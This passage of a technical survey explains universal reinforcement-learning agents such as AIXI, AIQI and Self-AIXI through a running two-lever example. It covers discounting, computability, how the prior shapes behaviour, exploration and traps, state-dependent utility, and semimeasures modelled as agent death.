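Each maximum has to come after the expectation over earlier percepts. If the agent had to commit to both pulls in advance, its best choice would be X twice, worth 1.2, compared with 1.1 for one pull of each and 1 for Y twice. Being able to react to the first payment adds 0.1. When expanded, the recursion alternates between a maximum over actions and an expectation over percepts. This computation is called expectimax. Leike and Hutter describe it as the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard planning method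 for chess programs, with chance in place of the opponent.

### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

An agent can choose a whole policy at the start or solve the recursion again at every step. The two approaches can differ harmlessly, because a policy chosen for its value at the start can prescribe any action after histories it never produces, such as those in which the agent pulled X when the plan was to pull Y. Leike and Hutter exclude this by requiring an optimal policy to reach the highest attainable value after every history.

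A more serious difference arises if the agent's discounts change with time. Let d_k(t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k d₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

As time passes, the agent may rescale the weights of all remaining rewards, but it cannot change the ratios between those weights. A fixed lifetime, in which the agent counts all rewards equally up to some final step, satisfies this condition.

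In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule among those that depend only on how far away a reward is. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains that with any other such rule, the rate at which someone would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another changes merely because the dates come closer. For example, Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

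In the two-lever example, this can stop the agent from ever trying Y. Suppose w is 0.2, and the agent gives the current reward a weight of 1 and the reward k steps ahead a weight of 0.6 × 0.9ᵏ. Compared with always pulling X, trying Y now is worth −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.032 more. Trying it at the next step is worth 0.173 more, because the loss of 0.4 is then discounted too. The agent therefore pulls X and plans to try Y next. It learns nothing from pulling X, so it makes the same calculation at every step and keeps postponing the trial. With ordinary discounts of 0.9ᵏ, trying Y now is worth 0.32 more and waiting a step only 0.288 more, so the agent tries it immediately.

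Lattimore and Hutter find the same failure in agents with a sliding horizon, which always look a fixed number of steps ahead. In their example, as in the previous section's example of waiting and acting, a single payment grows the longer the agent waits. An agent that always looks two steps ahead never collects it, while one with geometric discounts does. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a sliding horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare there, presumably because most strategic games do not reward delay in this way. They also bound the loss from small inconsistencies, so rounding errors in a geometric discount do little harm.

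*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) treats such inconsistency as bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. An agent that predicts them correctly can treat its later selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no self gains by changing only its own. Lattimore and Hutter take this approach, as does the 2008 paper. In the lever example, postponing Y forever is not an equilibrium, because a self that expected no later self to try Y would try it now to gain 0.032. In any equilibrium without randomisation, the agent tries Y within its first 18 steps.

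All this assumes that a best policy exists, which the continuity condition in the previous section guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter also allow discounts with an infinite sum, as long as the expected value of the remaining rewards tends to zero in every environment the agent might face. The example with two levers fails this condition if the agent can pull them forever without discounting.

### What is computable

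The recursion for the levers takes a few lines of arithmetic, but AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many environments, and some of their programs run forever without producing another percept. No general method can identify all of these programs, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

Leike and Hutter measure how uncomputable this makes AIXI. A problem is computable if a program gives the answer and stops. It is limit computable if a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. Harder problems require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program halts. Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical work.

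If the agent knows the environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, a policy within any fixed ε of the optimum is computable, while an exactly optimal policy is limit computable. The difference comes from ties. At w = 0.6 with one pull left, both levers are equally good, but a program that can only approximate their values ever more closely may never establish that they are equal. It doesn't need to establish this if the agent accepts a loss of up to ε.

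For AIXI with a finite lifetime, a policy within ε of the optimum is limit computable. With an infinite horizon and the usual definition of value, this is not true for some programming languages used to define K. The usual definition counts only rewards from histories that continue forever, and checking whether they do adds another level of difficulty. This matters only when the mixture's probabilities add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter restore the result by defining value through the recursion, which counts every reward the agent receives. The tolerance ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

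No version of AIXI is computable outright, and the proof uses the linearity of value. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then a computable environment μ could run that program and give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after its first departure. Because μ is computable, it has positive prior weight w_μ. AIXI follows its own policy, so in μ it always receives 0. It learns to predict this, and its expected value eventually falls below w_μ. But μ assigned probability 1 to every percept, so μ's weight is still at least w_μ. By linearity, departing is worth at least w_μ × 1, which is more than the expected value of AIXI's policy and so contradicts that policy's optimality.

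### Tree search with a small set of hypotheses

A practical agent has to restrict its hypotheses and search only part of the tree. Aslanides and colleagues tested such agents in mazes, usually on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile contains an invisible dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75.

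In one version, the agent knows the maze and gives equal weight to 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be. A richer set of hypotheses quickly becomes too large to list. If each tile of a 6 × 6 grid can be one of two types, there are 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, possible mazes. The other version therefore keeps separate beliefs about each tile. The agent can then also be unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they dispense reward, and updating its beliefs takes the same small amount of work on a grid of any size.

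Even with 100 hypotheses, searching the full tree is impractical. Five actions and up to 48 combinations of observation and reward give as many as 240⁶ branches over six steps, or about 190 trillion. The agents instead sampled 600 possible futures before each move, each six steps long. The sampling method favours actions that did well in earlier samples and gives a bonus to those it has rarely sampled. The bonus makes the search more thorough, but it does not reward the agent for exploring the maze. In the worst case, the work for one move scales with samples × steps × hypotheses × actions, which is 600 × 6 × 100 × 5, or 1.8 million.

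The agents discounted with γ = 0.99, so the first six steps carry only about 6% of the total discount weight. With the two levers, an agent that looked six steps ahead would try Y only if its weight on B exceeded about 0.2, whereas the threshold under the exact value function is 0.015. A short search can therefore remove most of the exploration that the value function would justify.

Aslanides and colleagues averaged each result over 50 runs. The agent with separate beliefs about each tile explored more of the maze and earned significantly more reward, although it knew less at the start. Because it had more to learn, it had more reason to move around and was less likely to get stuck. Its results seemed to vary more, since it sometimes found the dispenser and then left to look for a better one. Both agents effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

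They also tested Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true for a while and then draws again. This method provably approaches optimal behaviour, on average over time, in environments where AIXI may not. In the mazes it did worse than the approximation of AIXI. If the sampled hypothesis put the dispenser more than six steps away, the search could not reach it, so the agent had nothing useful to do. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per move and a horizon of ten, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them.

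Surprisingly, the approximation of AIXI did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward. One visit was then enough to rule out a tile, which left so few hypotheses that the short search had difficulty planning. These experiments are better evidence of the limits of short searches than of the merits of the ideal agents.

Genewein and colleagues describe a different approximation, which does not list hypotheses. As a large neural network trained to predict sequences from a very broad range of sources grows, its predictions can, in principle, approach those of a universal mixture. An agent could then plan using the network's predictions. They consider it an open question how far present-day models, which developers train further with rewards, learn to plan implicitly.

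### A prior over returns

Kim and Lee's agent from February 2026, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It puts its prior on return-predictors, rules that take a history and an action and give probabilities for the return that will follow. It later compares each rule's predictions with the returns it obtained and updates the rules' weights in the usual way. At each step it averages the predictions, calculates the expected return of every action and picks the action with the highest. With a small probability τ it picks an action at random instead.

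A return is known only after all its rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore predicts the return over a limited number of steps H, rounded down to one of M levels, and inserts completed returns into its history every N steps.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best attainable value and stays there, but they give no bound on how long this takes. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their conditions allow 1,000 levels, returns over 66 steps, an interval of 104 steps and one random choice per thousand steps.

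AIQI explores differently from AIXI. With the two levers and these settings, AIQI will pull Y at random about once in 2,000 steps. An AIXI-like agent with w = 0.2 would try Y on the first step, because it can calculate the value of trying it. At w = 0.1 it would never try Y, whereas AIQI, if it is in B, will eventually discover that Y gives reward. In A, AIQI keeps occasionally pulling Y for no reward, but this loss is within ε.

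The proof requires the agent's prior to give positive weight to the correct hypothesis, a condition called a "grain of truth". For AIQI, the correct hypothesis is the rule that correctly predicts the returns of its own policy. That policy depends on AIQI's predictions, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it using a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. They also show that when AIQI takes over from another policy, it may learn which action was best for its predecessor. That action can differ from the best one for an agent that behaves optimally from then on. AIXI, by contrast, can learn to act optimally from another policy's history whenever some policy can.

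### A prior over the agent's own policy

AIXI cannot appear in its own hypotheses because they are all computable, in a slightly extended sense, and AIXI is not. It therefore treats its policy as separate from the world.

Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the mixture of environments and adds a second mixture over policies it might be following. It uses both to predict the value of each action and picks the one with the highest predicted value, without planning ahead. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of its optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They replace that proof with one for a version of the agent that sometimes acts at random.

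*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts a single prior over "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. In AIXI's update, the probability of the agent's own actions is the same factor for every environment, so it cancels out. By contrast, universes can give different probabilities for the same action, so the agent's choice can change their weights and serve as evidence about the rest of the world.

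Suppose the agent has one pull left and considers two universes. In one, with weight 0.2, lever Y pays and the agent pulls Y with probability 0.9. In the other, with weight 0.8, Y does not pay and the agent pulls Y with probability 0.1. If the agent pulls Y, the weight of the universe where Y pays rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, before any payment arrives. Y is therefore worth 0.69 to the agent and X is worth 0.6, so it pulls Y. AIXI, with the same weight of 0.2 on the universe where Y pays, would pull X.

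Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory: the agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, so it ignores what pulling a lever would reveal about how someone wired the machine. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An evidential agent cooperates because its copy will make the same choice.

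The paper argues that a complexity prior leads naturally to such links. Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two different ones, so universes with similar agents start with more weight. This supports the link between copies, but not every correlation an agent might start with. If the agent with the levers met many such machines and pulled one lever on each, it would always pull Y, whether or not Y gave a reward. A universe in which its choice has nothing to do with the wiring would predict the results better, and would gain weight if the prior included it.

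A grain of truth is harder to secure than for an ordinary agent, because the true universe contains the agent and possibly others that are modelling it. The paper again uses reflective oracles to construct a prior that includes that universe. Its agents then learn to predict each other consistently, and their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including those about itself.

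## How much of the agent's behaviour the prior decides

AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. This language is called the reference machine because it is defined by a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this choice can decide almost everything AIXI does.

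### Changing the language in prediction

A universal language can run programs from any other language using an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Switching languages therefore adds at most c bits to the shortest program for any environment, and lowers the environment's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ.

The choice of programming language behind the prior matters little for pure prediction. If a predictor uses a prior that favours short programs to guess each bit of a program's output, the number of wrong guesses is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that prints the same sequence. Changing the language therefore adds only a bounded number of errors, however long the sequence is. The predictor receives the next bit whatever it guessed, so a bad hypothesis loses weight each time it leads to an error.

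An agent that only pulls lever X never sees the reward lever Y would have given, so a false hypothesis about Y can keep its weight for ever.

### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent has a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which every program consists of m extra bits, one for each step, followed by an ordinary program in the original language. If the bit for a step is 1, the program receives the opposite of the agent's action at that step.

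All 2ᵐ strings of extra bits have the same weight. The ordinary programs therefore receive every possible sequence of m actions with equal weight, whatever the agent does. The percepts do not depend on the actions, so all policies have the same value. AIXI's actions then depend only on how it breaks ties.

An agent has two pulls left and gives equal weight to environment A, where Y pays nothing, and environment B, where Y pays 1. Two pulls of X are worth 1.2, one pull of each lever is worth 1.1, and two pulls of Y are worth 1. Under the indifference prior, each pull is equally likely to reach either lever, whichever one the agent chooses, so every policy is worth 1.1, the average over the four possible sequences.

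The construction is artificial. For a lifetime of 100 steps, the language has no programs of 100 bits or fewer, and from step 101 the actions have their usual effects again, so an agent that lived longer would no longer be indifferent. Prediction has a similar weakness. If every program is longer than 100 bits, a bound on the number of errors does not limit errors in the first 100 guesses.

### The dogmatic prior

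Leike and Hutter's other construction also works for agents with an infinite lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, however bad. Let ν be an environment that imitates the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. The weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows, and only the 1 to ε ratio between the weights of ν and ξ matters here. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts with a belief of about 0.99 (1/1.01) in ν and about 0.0099 in ξ.

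ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the belief in ν is still 0.99 after a million steps.

Leike and Hutter scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1. A departure is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the new prior is at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

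Obeying π has the same value under ν as under ξ. The agent therefore obeys π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.01.

If π is "always pull X" and ξ gives equal weight to A and B, the agent now considers three environments. A and B have weights of about 0.005 each, and the third has a weight of 0.99. In the third, X gives a reward of 0.6 until the first pull of Y, after which neither lever ever gives a reward again. Pulling X is worth 0.6 per step, and any plan that pulls Y next is worth less than 0.01. In the original game, a patient agent would try Y even if its weight on B was only 0.02. Here even a patient agent won't try Y, because it expects to lose all its future reward and not just the reward from one pull.

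The agent could easily refute its false belief by pulling Y. In B, the first pull of Y would give a reward of 1. In A, it would give no reward, but the next pull of X would give 0.6. Either reward would reduce the weight of ν to zero. The agent doesn't pull Y because it is 99% sure that it would lose all future reward by doing so.

As a predictor, ξ′ is hardly worse than ξ. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total surprise is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, higher, however long the sequence. Yet the same bias can keep an agent from ever trying the better lever.

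The prior can no longer make an agent follow π once the agent expects almost no reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter describe a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, it averages 1/3 per bit, and AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior sticks to it, although random guessing would average 1/2. But an agent that looks only one step ahead departs from π once it has learned that π's next guess will be wrong. It then expects a reward of about 0 from following π at that step, so even a slim chance of reward from departing is better.

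### Which policies and agents this affects

An agent with a finite lifetime has only finitely many possible histories. Following π has positive value under ξ after each of them, so some ε is smaller than all of these values. With that ε, the agent never has a reason to depart from π. For any policy of such an agent, there is therefore a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

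The choice of prior can make an agent with an infinite lifetime copy any computable policy π until the remaining discount weight is negligible. For example, if γ is 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the total discount weight, so an agent that copies π for 459 steps has a value within 0.01 of π's in every environment.

The original proof requires the mixture ξ to be one of the environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, removes this requirement by giving each environment a punishing copy and moving most of that environment's weight to the copy. The problem therefore affects Bayesian agents in general, as long as their hypotheses include harm they cannot undo. If A and B are the only candidates, no hypothesis includes such harm, and any positive weight on B is enough to make a sufficiently patient agent try Y.

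The prior can also decide the behaviour of a group of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any set of deterministic policies in any environment with several agents, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy optimal and that nothing the agent sees will contradict. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents could cooperate forever because each believes that a single defection would end all its rewards. The result holds both for ordinary Bayesian agents and for those that model themselves. It arises partly because the agents are uncertain about the reward function, and evidence from their actual behaviour does not constrain their beliefs about the rewards for other actions.

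Leike's thesis also shows that the way a prior is written down can make an agent fail, even if the prior's weights stay the same. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, runs only programs that it can prove never overstate the value of their own policy. Leike defines a reference machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs a program, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves exactly like the original and defines the same prior. But to verify any program on the new machine, AIXItl would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out for the proof system it uses. AIXItl therefore verifies no programs and never acts.

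### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When the set of environments is small, this criterion can rule out some policies. Suppose an agent with two pulls considers only environments A and B. Pulling X and then Y earns 0.6 in A and 1.6 in B. Trying Y first, and switching to X only if Y fails, earns 0.6 in A and 2 in B. The first plan is therefore not Pareto optimal.

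However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Any policy and a rival to it must first choose different actions at some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 for ever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment. For the plan of pulling X and then Y, such an environment would give a reward of 1 for ever after an initial X and 0 for ever after an initial Y. The proof works even if the policy is uncomputable, because the environment needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

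Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, a policy's value averaged over all environments with simplicity weights, does distinguish between policies. But the result depends on the reference machine. AIXI gets the highest score if the agent and the measure use the same one. If they differ, Leike and Hutter prove the following for any ε above zero:

- Some versions of AIXI score within ε of the lowest possible score. Some computable policy comes that close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy it.
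- For any fixed version of AIXI, some universal prior gives it a score of at most ε. To get such a prior, put a weight of 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. All policies with a different first action then score at least 1 − ε.
- Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal prior.

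Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike's thesis concludes that the evidence now supports only a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the prior.

### The search for a natural language

These priors are deliberately perverse, and a sensible person might choose a more natural language, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One proposal is to require that the chosen language and some ordinary language each have a short interpreter for the other. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its language needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs.

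Requiring short interpreters between the prior's language and an ordinary one would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary language, the policy π and ε, which takes few bits if π is as simple as "always pull X". Someone would also have to choose the ordinary language.

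In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a universal machine. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which depends on the length of the interpreter. He then looked for weights over machines that would stay the same as machines simulate one another, but no such weights exist.

Much milder differences between priors also affect behaviour. In one maze experiment, Aslanides and colleagues compared an agent that gave equal weight to every dispenser location with one that always acted on the simplest hypothesis it had not yet refuted. All the hypotheses had programs of about the same length, so the researchers ranked them by the dispenser's position, row by row from the corner where the agent started. The agent with this ranking did significantly better when the dispenser always gave a reward, because it checked nearby tiles first. The other agent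 often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching near the start. The ranking helped in these mazes, but the definition of simplicity did not require it.

### Adding exploration

A better prior cannot solve the whole problem. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior, so for each such prior there are computable environments where AIXI's value never approaches the best value attainable from its current position.

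The proof uses an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads to a long period without reward, which gets longer the later the agent explores. If the agent kept exploring forever, it would learn to expect almost no reward whenever it explored. But it always gives this environment at least its prior weight, so the safe action keeps a definite expected value. The agent therefore stops exploring at some point. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards exploration leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never discovers the change, so it gets 1/2 less reward per step than it could.

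To avoid this failure, an agent has to keep exploring, and each exploration has to last long enough to find rewards that arrive late. The usual measure of this length is the effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and a share of 1%, the effective horizon is the 459 steps calculated above.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, normally acts like AIXI. When the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, it maximises information instead of reward for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time. If the horizon grows more slowly than time, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best attainable value tends to zero for any reference machine. In Aslanides and colleagues' mazes, an agent that sought only information walked past the reward dispenser and explored more than 90%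 of one maze in 440 steps.

In the example with the dogmatic prior, pulling Y and then X would reveal whether the agent is in A, B or hell. The test's expected information gain is about 0.09 bits. If we ignore discounting, BayesExp runs the test once its threshold is below that number, even though it is still 99% sure that it will never receive another reward.

Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, acts on it for an effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in its class. With the dogmatic prior, it pulls Y only when it draws B, which happens about once in 200 draws. If each draw lasts 459 steps, an agent in B waits more than 90,000 steps on average before it first tries the better lever. This is consistent with the proof, which puts no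 limit on how long the shortfall takes to shrink.

This exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike's thesis describes a machine with 101 levers, of which the first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever gets 1 less in total than an agent that knows the best lever from the start, while Thompson sampling gets about 50 less because it searches for the best lever.

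An optimistic agent plans for the most favourable environment that it has not ruled out. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showed that such an agent can also be asymptotically optimal. In the lever example, B gives the most reward, so the agent tries Y immediately, however small its weight on B. The method has to restrict the environments it considers at any one time, because for any action the agent might take next, some computable environment fits the evidence and gives the maximum reward for that action.

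Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists convergence to the best attainable value with probability one, a stronger property than convergence on average, as impossible. Leike's thesis corrects this, because the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. The form of Thompson sampling that Leike analyses does not have the stronger property, but he expects that a version that draws a new environment at every step could achieve it under strong assumptions about the discounts.

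### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the dogmatic prior's warning is true and one pull of Y ends all rewards, the optimistic agent loses everything on its first step. Thompson sampling does so when it first draws B, and BayesExp does so if its threshold is low enough. AIXI, which looked irrational when the warning was false, collects 0.6 for ever. An agent that always pulls X cannot tell whether the warning is true, because it observes the same thing either way.

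An agent that ends up in hell can still be asymptotically optimal, because all actions there are equally bad and so every action is optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent even has to enter possible traps, in case they contain a large reward. Leike's thesis puts it this way, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

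Regret is a stricter measure, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the start. Suppose there are two possible environments. In the first, one initial action leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to 0 at every step. The second environment is the same with the actions swapped. Whichever action the agent takes, its regret after m steps is m in one of the environments. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both. Learning cannot reduce this regret, because the agent has no evidence when it makes the only choice that matters.

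Better guarantees require an assumption about the world. An environment is recoverable if the value an agent loses by having acted badly so far tends to zero over time, provided that it acts optimally from now on. In recoverable environments, Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the discounts are suitable. A fixed discount factor makes recoverability hard to satisfy, because a repair that takes ten steps always takes up the same share of the agent's remaining discount weight. With discounts such as e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks further ahead over time, so that share shrinks towards zero.

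Ordinary Bayesian agents, with no added exploration, are also asymptotically optimal under a strong enough assumption of this kind. It is enough that their horizon keeps growing and that every environment they consider has finitely many states and lets them reach every state again whatever policy they follow. The dogmatic prior is then impossible, because none of the hypotheses contains a hell. But an agent that considers only such environments is certain that it cannot do permanent harm, which would be a dangerous belief in a world where it can.

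### Why choices do not separate prior from utility

So far, only the prior has changed. If the utility function can change too, an observer who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to infer its prior, because a change in utility can exactly cancel the effect of a change in the prior.

Suppose that utility may depend on the environment as well as the history, so the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ_ν w_ν Σ_h ν^π(h) u(ν, h).

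If we double u in environment B and halve B's weight, their product stays the same, and so does the value of every policy. The weights no longer add up to one, so we divide them all by their new sum. This multiplies every value by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

For example, suppose A and B each have a weight of 1/2. With one pull left, X is worth 0.6 and Y is worth 0.5. Halving B's weight and renormalising gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3. The utilities in B are doubled, to 1.2 for X's payment and 2 for Y's. X is then worth 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.8, and Y is worth 1/3 × 2 ≈ 0.67. Both values are 4/3 times what they were.

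The agent's choices therefore do not show whether it considers A and B equally likely, or considers B half as likely but cares twice as much about what happens there. Watching it learn doesn't help, since new evidence multiplies the weights by the same factors in both descriptions. Likewise, the dogmatic agent behaves exactly like one that considers ν and ξ equally likely but cares a hundred times as much about rewards in ν.

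This freedom shrinks when utility depends only on the history. Pulling X and receiving 0.6 is the same history in A and B, so it must have the same utility in both, and we can no longer double the utility in B alone.

Some freedom remains, however. Replace the weights with any other positive weights, and call the resulting mixture η. For a finite lifetime, the utility

u′(h) = u(h) ξ(h)/η(h)

then gives every policy the same value as before. If B's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the utility of receiving 1 from Y rises from 1 to 1.5, while a payment from X keeps its utility of 0.6. X is still worth 0.6, and Y is still worth 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5. Other utilities would do as well. If receiving 1 from Y has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing from it has a utility of 0.25, Y is again worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.5.

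An observer has to know more about the utility to recover the prior from choices. If the utility is the reward, one pull is enough. The observer can vary what X pays, and the agent will switch from Y to X when that payment exceeds its weight on B. If the observer knows only that a payment's utility doesn't depend on which lever it came from, a third lever that pays 1 with a known probability w, and nothing otherwise, can help. The agent is indifferent between this lever and Y exactly when w equals its weight on B.

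Economists and statisticians know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived a unique set of probabilities from a person's preferences, but he assumed that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss for the same prize, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because he would not enjoy the money without her.

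Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that even if we assume something has the same value in every state, a person's preferences do not determine their probabilities until we choose what that something is. In their example, a dollar is worth 100 yen in state A and 200 yen in state B, and a person is indifferent between receiving a dollar in A and a dollar in B. If dollars have the same value in both states, the person considers the states equally likely, but if yen do, the person gives A a probability of 2/3.

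In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Besides observing the person's actual choices, they ask what the person would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities. The hypothetical choices reveal how much the person cares about outcomes in each state, and the actual choices then reveal the person's own probabilities. If an artificial agent has an explicit prior and utility function, its designer can read both directly. An observer who has to infer them from the agent's behaviour needs either such hypothetical choices or an assumption about what the agent values equally in different environments.

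## What happens when the prior's probabilities do not add up to one

In the coin and lever games, the agent receives a percept after every action. AIXI's mixture also contains environments that may stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. The agent's choices then depend on how it treats the missing probability.

### Why the mixture contains models that stop

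A mixture of programs that never stop predicting would avoid the problem, but no computer can list exactly those programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence of bits. A program could then run this predictor at every step and print a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, so no such predictor can exist. If a computer could list exactly the programs that never stop predicting, their mixture would be such a predictor.

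A computer can list all programs, but the halting problem prevents it from filtering out those that stop printing. The mixture of all programs escapes Putnam's argument because it is not fully computable. A computer can only approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, raising its estimates as it finds more programs that print the sequence so far.

A semimeasure is a function that assigns probabilities in this way, with possible gaps. The semimeasure loss of an environment ν, after history h and action a, is the size of the gap:

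L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

If the loss is zero after every history, ν is a measure, which is an ordinary probability distribution.

Suppose an agent gives weight 0.8 to an environment where the next reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and weight 0.2 to an environment whose program loops at this point. The mixture gives each reward a probability of 0.4, so the probabilities add up to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. If a reward arrives, the looping program's weight falls to zero. However, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that the loss of a universal mixture never disappears completely. This is because, whatever has happened so far, some program prints exactly that and then stops.

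### Rewards received before the end

The original definition of AIXI's value does not work well when an interaction can end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first yields a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second yields a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original definition excludes rewards from histories that end, so the agent chooses the second action.

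The recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives:

V_ν(π) = Σ_t Σ_h γ_t r_t ν^π(h)

Here the inner sum covers all histories h of length t, and r_t is the last reward in h. The action that gives a reward of 1 now has the higher value. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment could really end.

### The missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall from one as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. A policy chooses an action only after a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again.

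A more familiar way to model death is an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives the same percept at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if this state has a reward of 0. They add a death percept to any environment μ. The probability of this percept is μ's loss at that step, and once it appears, it repeats forever. All other percepts keep their probabilities, so the total is now one. The new histories add only rewards of 0, so the value of every policy is unchanged.

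An agent that maximises value behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even if its designer never chose that number. No outcome is worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0.

Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can, because every further step would lower its return.

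Adding a constant b to every reward changes no choices if the environment cannot end. If it can, the agent collects the constant only while it survives, and the value of a policy changes by b·S(π), where

S(π) = Σ_t γ_t × (probability that the percept at step t arrives).

S(π) is the policy's expected survival time, with later steps discounted. A positive b favours policies that survive longer, and a negative b favours those that end sooner.

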